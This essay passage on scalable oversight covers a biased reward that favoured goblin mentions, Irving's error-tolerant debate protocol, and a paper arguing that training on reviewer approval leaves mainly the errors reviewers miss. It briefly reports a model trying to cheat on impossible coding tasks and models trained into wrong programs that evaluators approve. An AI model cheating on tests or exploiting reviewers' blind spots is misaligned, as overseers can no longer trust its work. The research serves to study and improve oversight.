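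Sometimes an auditor can count instead of judging quality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models began habitually mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the search. Its use had risen by 175%, but at the time this "did not look especially alarming".

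The habit grew in later models. OpenAI then counted mentions of goblins for each personality that users could select. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which makes them nearly 80 times as frequent in a Nerdy response as in any other. OpenAI next compared responses to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher.

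Nothing in this account suggests that human raters favored mentions of goblins, so it is an example of a biased reward signal, whatever the source of the bias. It is still encouraging for auditors, because software can count words in millions of responses, so having few human ratings no longer limits them. But someone first has to suspect that the model mentions goblins too often.

### Asking people different questions

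An auditor who can't remove people's errors might be able to avoid relying on them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute explores this for debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. He starts from an ideal procedure that would reach a safe conclusion by asking people a vast number of questions. Running it in full is impractical, so the debate skips most of the steps and asks people only about the points in dispute.

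The procedure has to handle both noise and systematic error in people's answers. Sampling enough answers can overcome noise, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to use different questions. Raters who see the flattering answer about antibiotics may keep approving it no matter how many of them are asked, but the same raters might answer correctly if asked whether antibiotics kill viruses.

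This works only if people aren't wrong about too much. Irving assumes that they are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Unlike the flip rate in earlier sections, ε measures errors that asking again doesn't correct. He proposes a debate that tolerates these errors. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the human answer with anything he likes.

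Suppose ε is 1%, and Alice could prove her point with any of 50 kinds of question, each making up 0.1% of the total. Bob can mark only ten kinds, so she uses one of the other 40. If only five kinds would work, Bob marks them all and she loses, even if her statement is true. Irving concludes that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her side survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions. He is less sure what happens with realistic limits on computing power.

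In practice, Bob can't write out a rule covering every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of him before the debate, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. The judge resets Cliff every time so that his answers can't depend on how the debate is going. The judge also tests him on sample questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. If Cliff would reject more than 1% of questions, a sample of 300 has at least a 95% chance of including one he rejects. But Cliff would have to work out a good strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

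Irving himself points out a more serious weakness, which is that the fraction ε depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer toward strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. If half the questions in a debate come from that 1%, the judge is wrong half the time. A policy that searches for responses its raters misjudge creates the same problem. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer enough of them correctly.

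In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no source of correct answers to compare with the human ones. Sampling can establish how often Cliff rejects a question, because Cliff's verdicts can be counted, but it can't establish how often people are wrong about those questions.

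Dai adds a pessimistic analogy, though he isn't sure how relevant it is. In it, the judge always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Questions about that program are a tiny fraction of all such questions, so Bob can mark every one of them, and Alice will lose unless she can prove her case without the judge.

Irving replies that in some cases, teams with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, and comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about ε. This also requires knowing which distribution of questions to sample, which he says is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stop being useful for the task at hand, then lower it a little, though he concedes that this option "isn't amazing".

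Dai's objection largely stands. The first part of the reply is slower expert review again, which can't reveal errors that the experts share with everyone else. It is still useful, because a developer who finds that experts reverse 5% of ordinary answers knows that an ε of 1% is too low. The second part sets the amount of protection by how much developers can give up for it, which has no connection with how often people are wrong.

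### Mistakes that survive review

Irving's worry about debaters applies to any work that AI systems learn to do by pleasing reviewers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote, applies it to a common plan for making advanced AI safe, in which AI agents do more and more of the safety research. The paper argues that even agents with no intention of sabotaging the work could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that the next system is safe.

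Much of this research consists of tasks with no clear criteria for success, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one. Human judgment is systematically flawed on some of those tasks. Training on human approval teaches agents to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately ones that reviewers miss.

An invented example shows what this does to an audit. An agent's reports contain 1,000 errors, half of them obvious and half subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each round of training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them. Before training, the auditor planted an even mix of obvious and subtle errors, and so believes that reviewers catch half of all errors:

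| | Errors reviewers find | Errors the auditor infers | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one round | 90 | 180 | 500 |
| After two rounds | 45 | 90 | 410 |

Training has removed 59% of the errors in the reports, but the auditor thinks it has removed 91%. After two rounds nearly all the remaining errors are subtle, so reviewers catch only 11% of them.

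Bowkis and colleagues don't measure this effect. They support their argument partly with reports of misbehavior in current models, such as one in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is closer to a direct test. In it, evaluators approved more of the model's wrong programs after the model was trained.

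The paper also warns that combining evidence can lead to overconfidence when the sources share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each halve the odds that a new system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal). If the odds start out even and the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and provide no evidence if it is false, the probability is about 5%. AI agents trained on the same data may share such assumptions more often than human researchers do, and human reviewers who share a bias may all overlook these assumptions.

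The researchers suggest testing review methods on problems with known answers. These could be tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for anyone else, or research projects that people finished after the AI's training data ends. They also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with help from AI. Because the first team would look for errors that reviewers miss, the contest should give a more realistic catch rate than planting errors at random.
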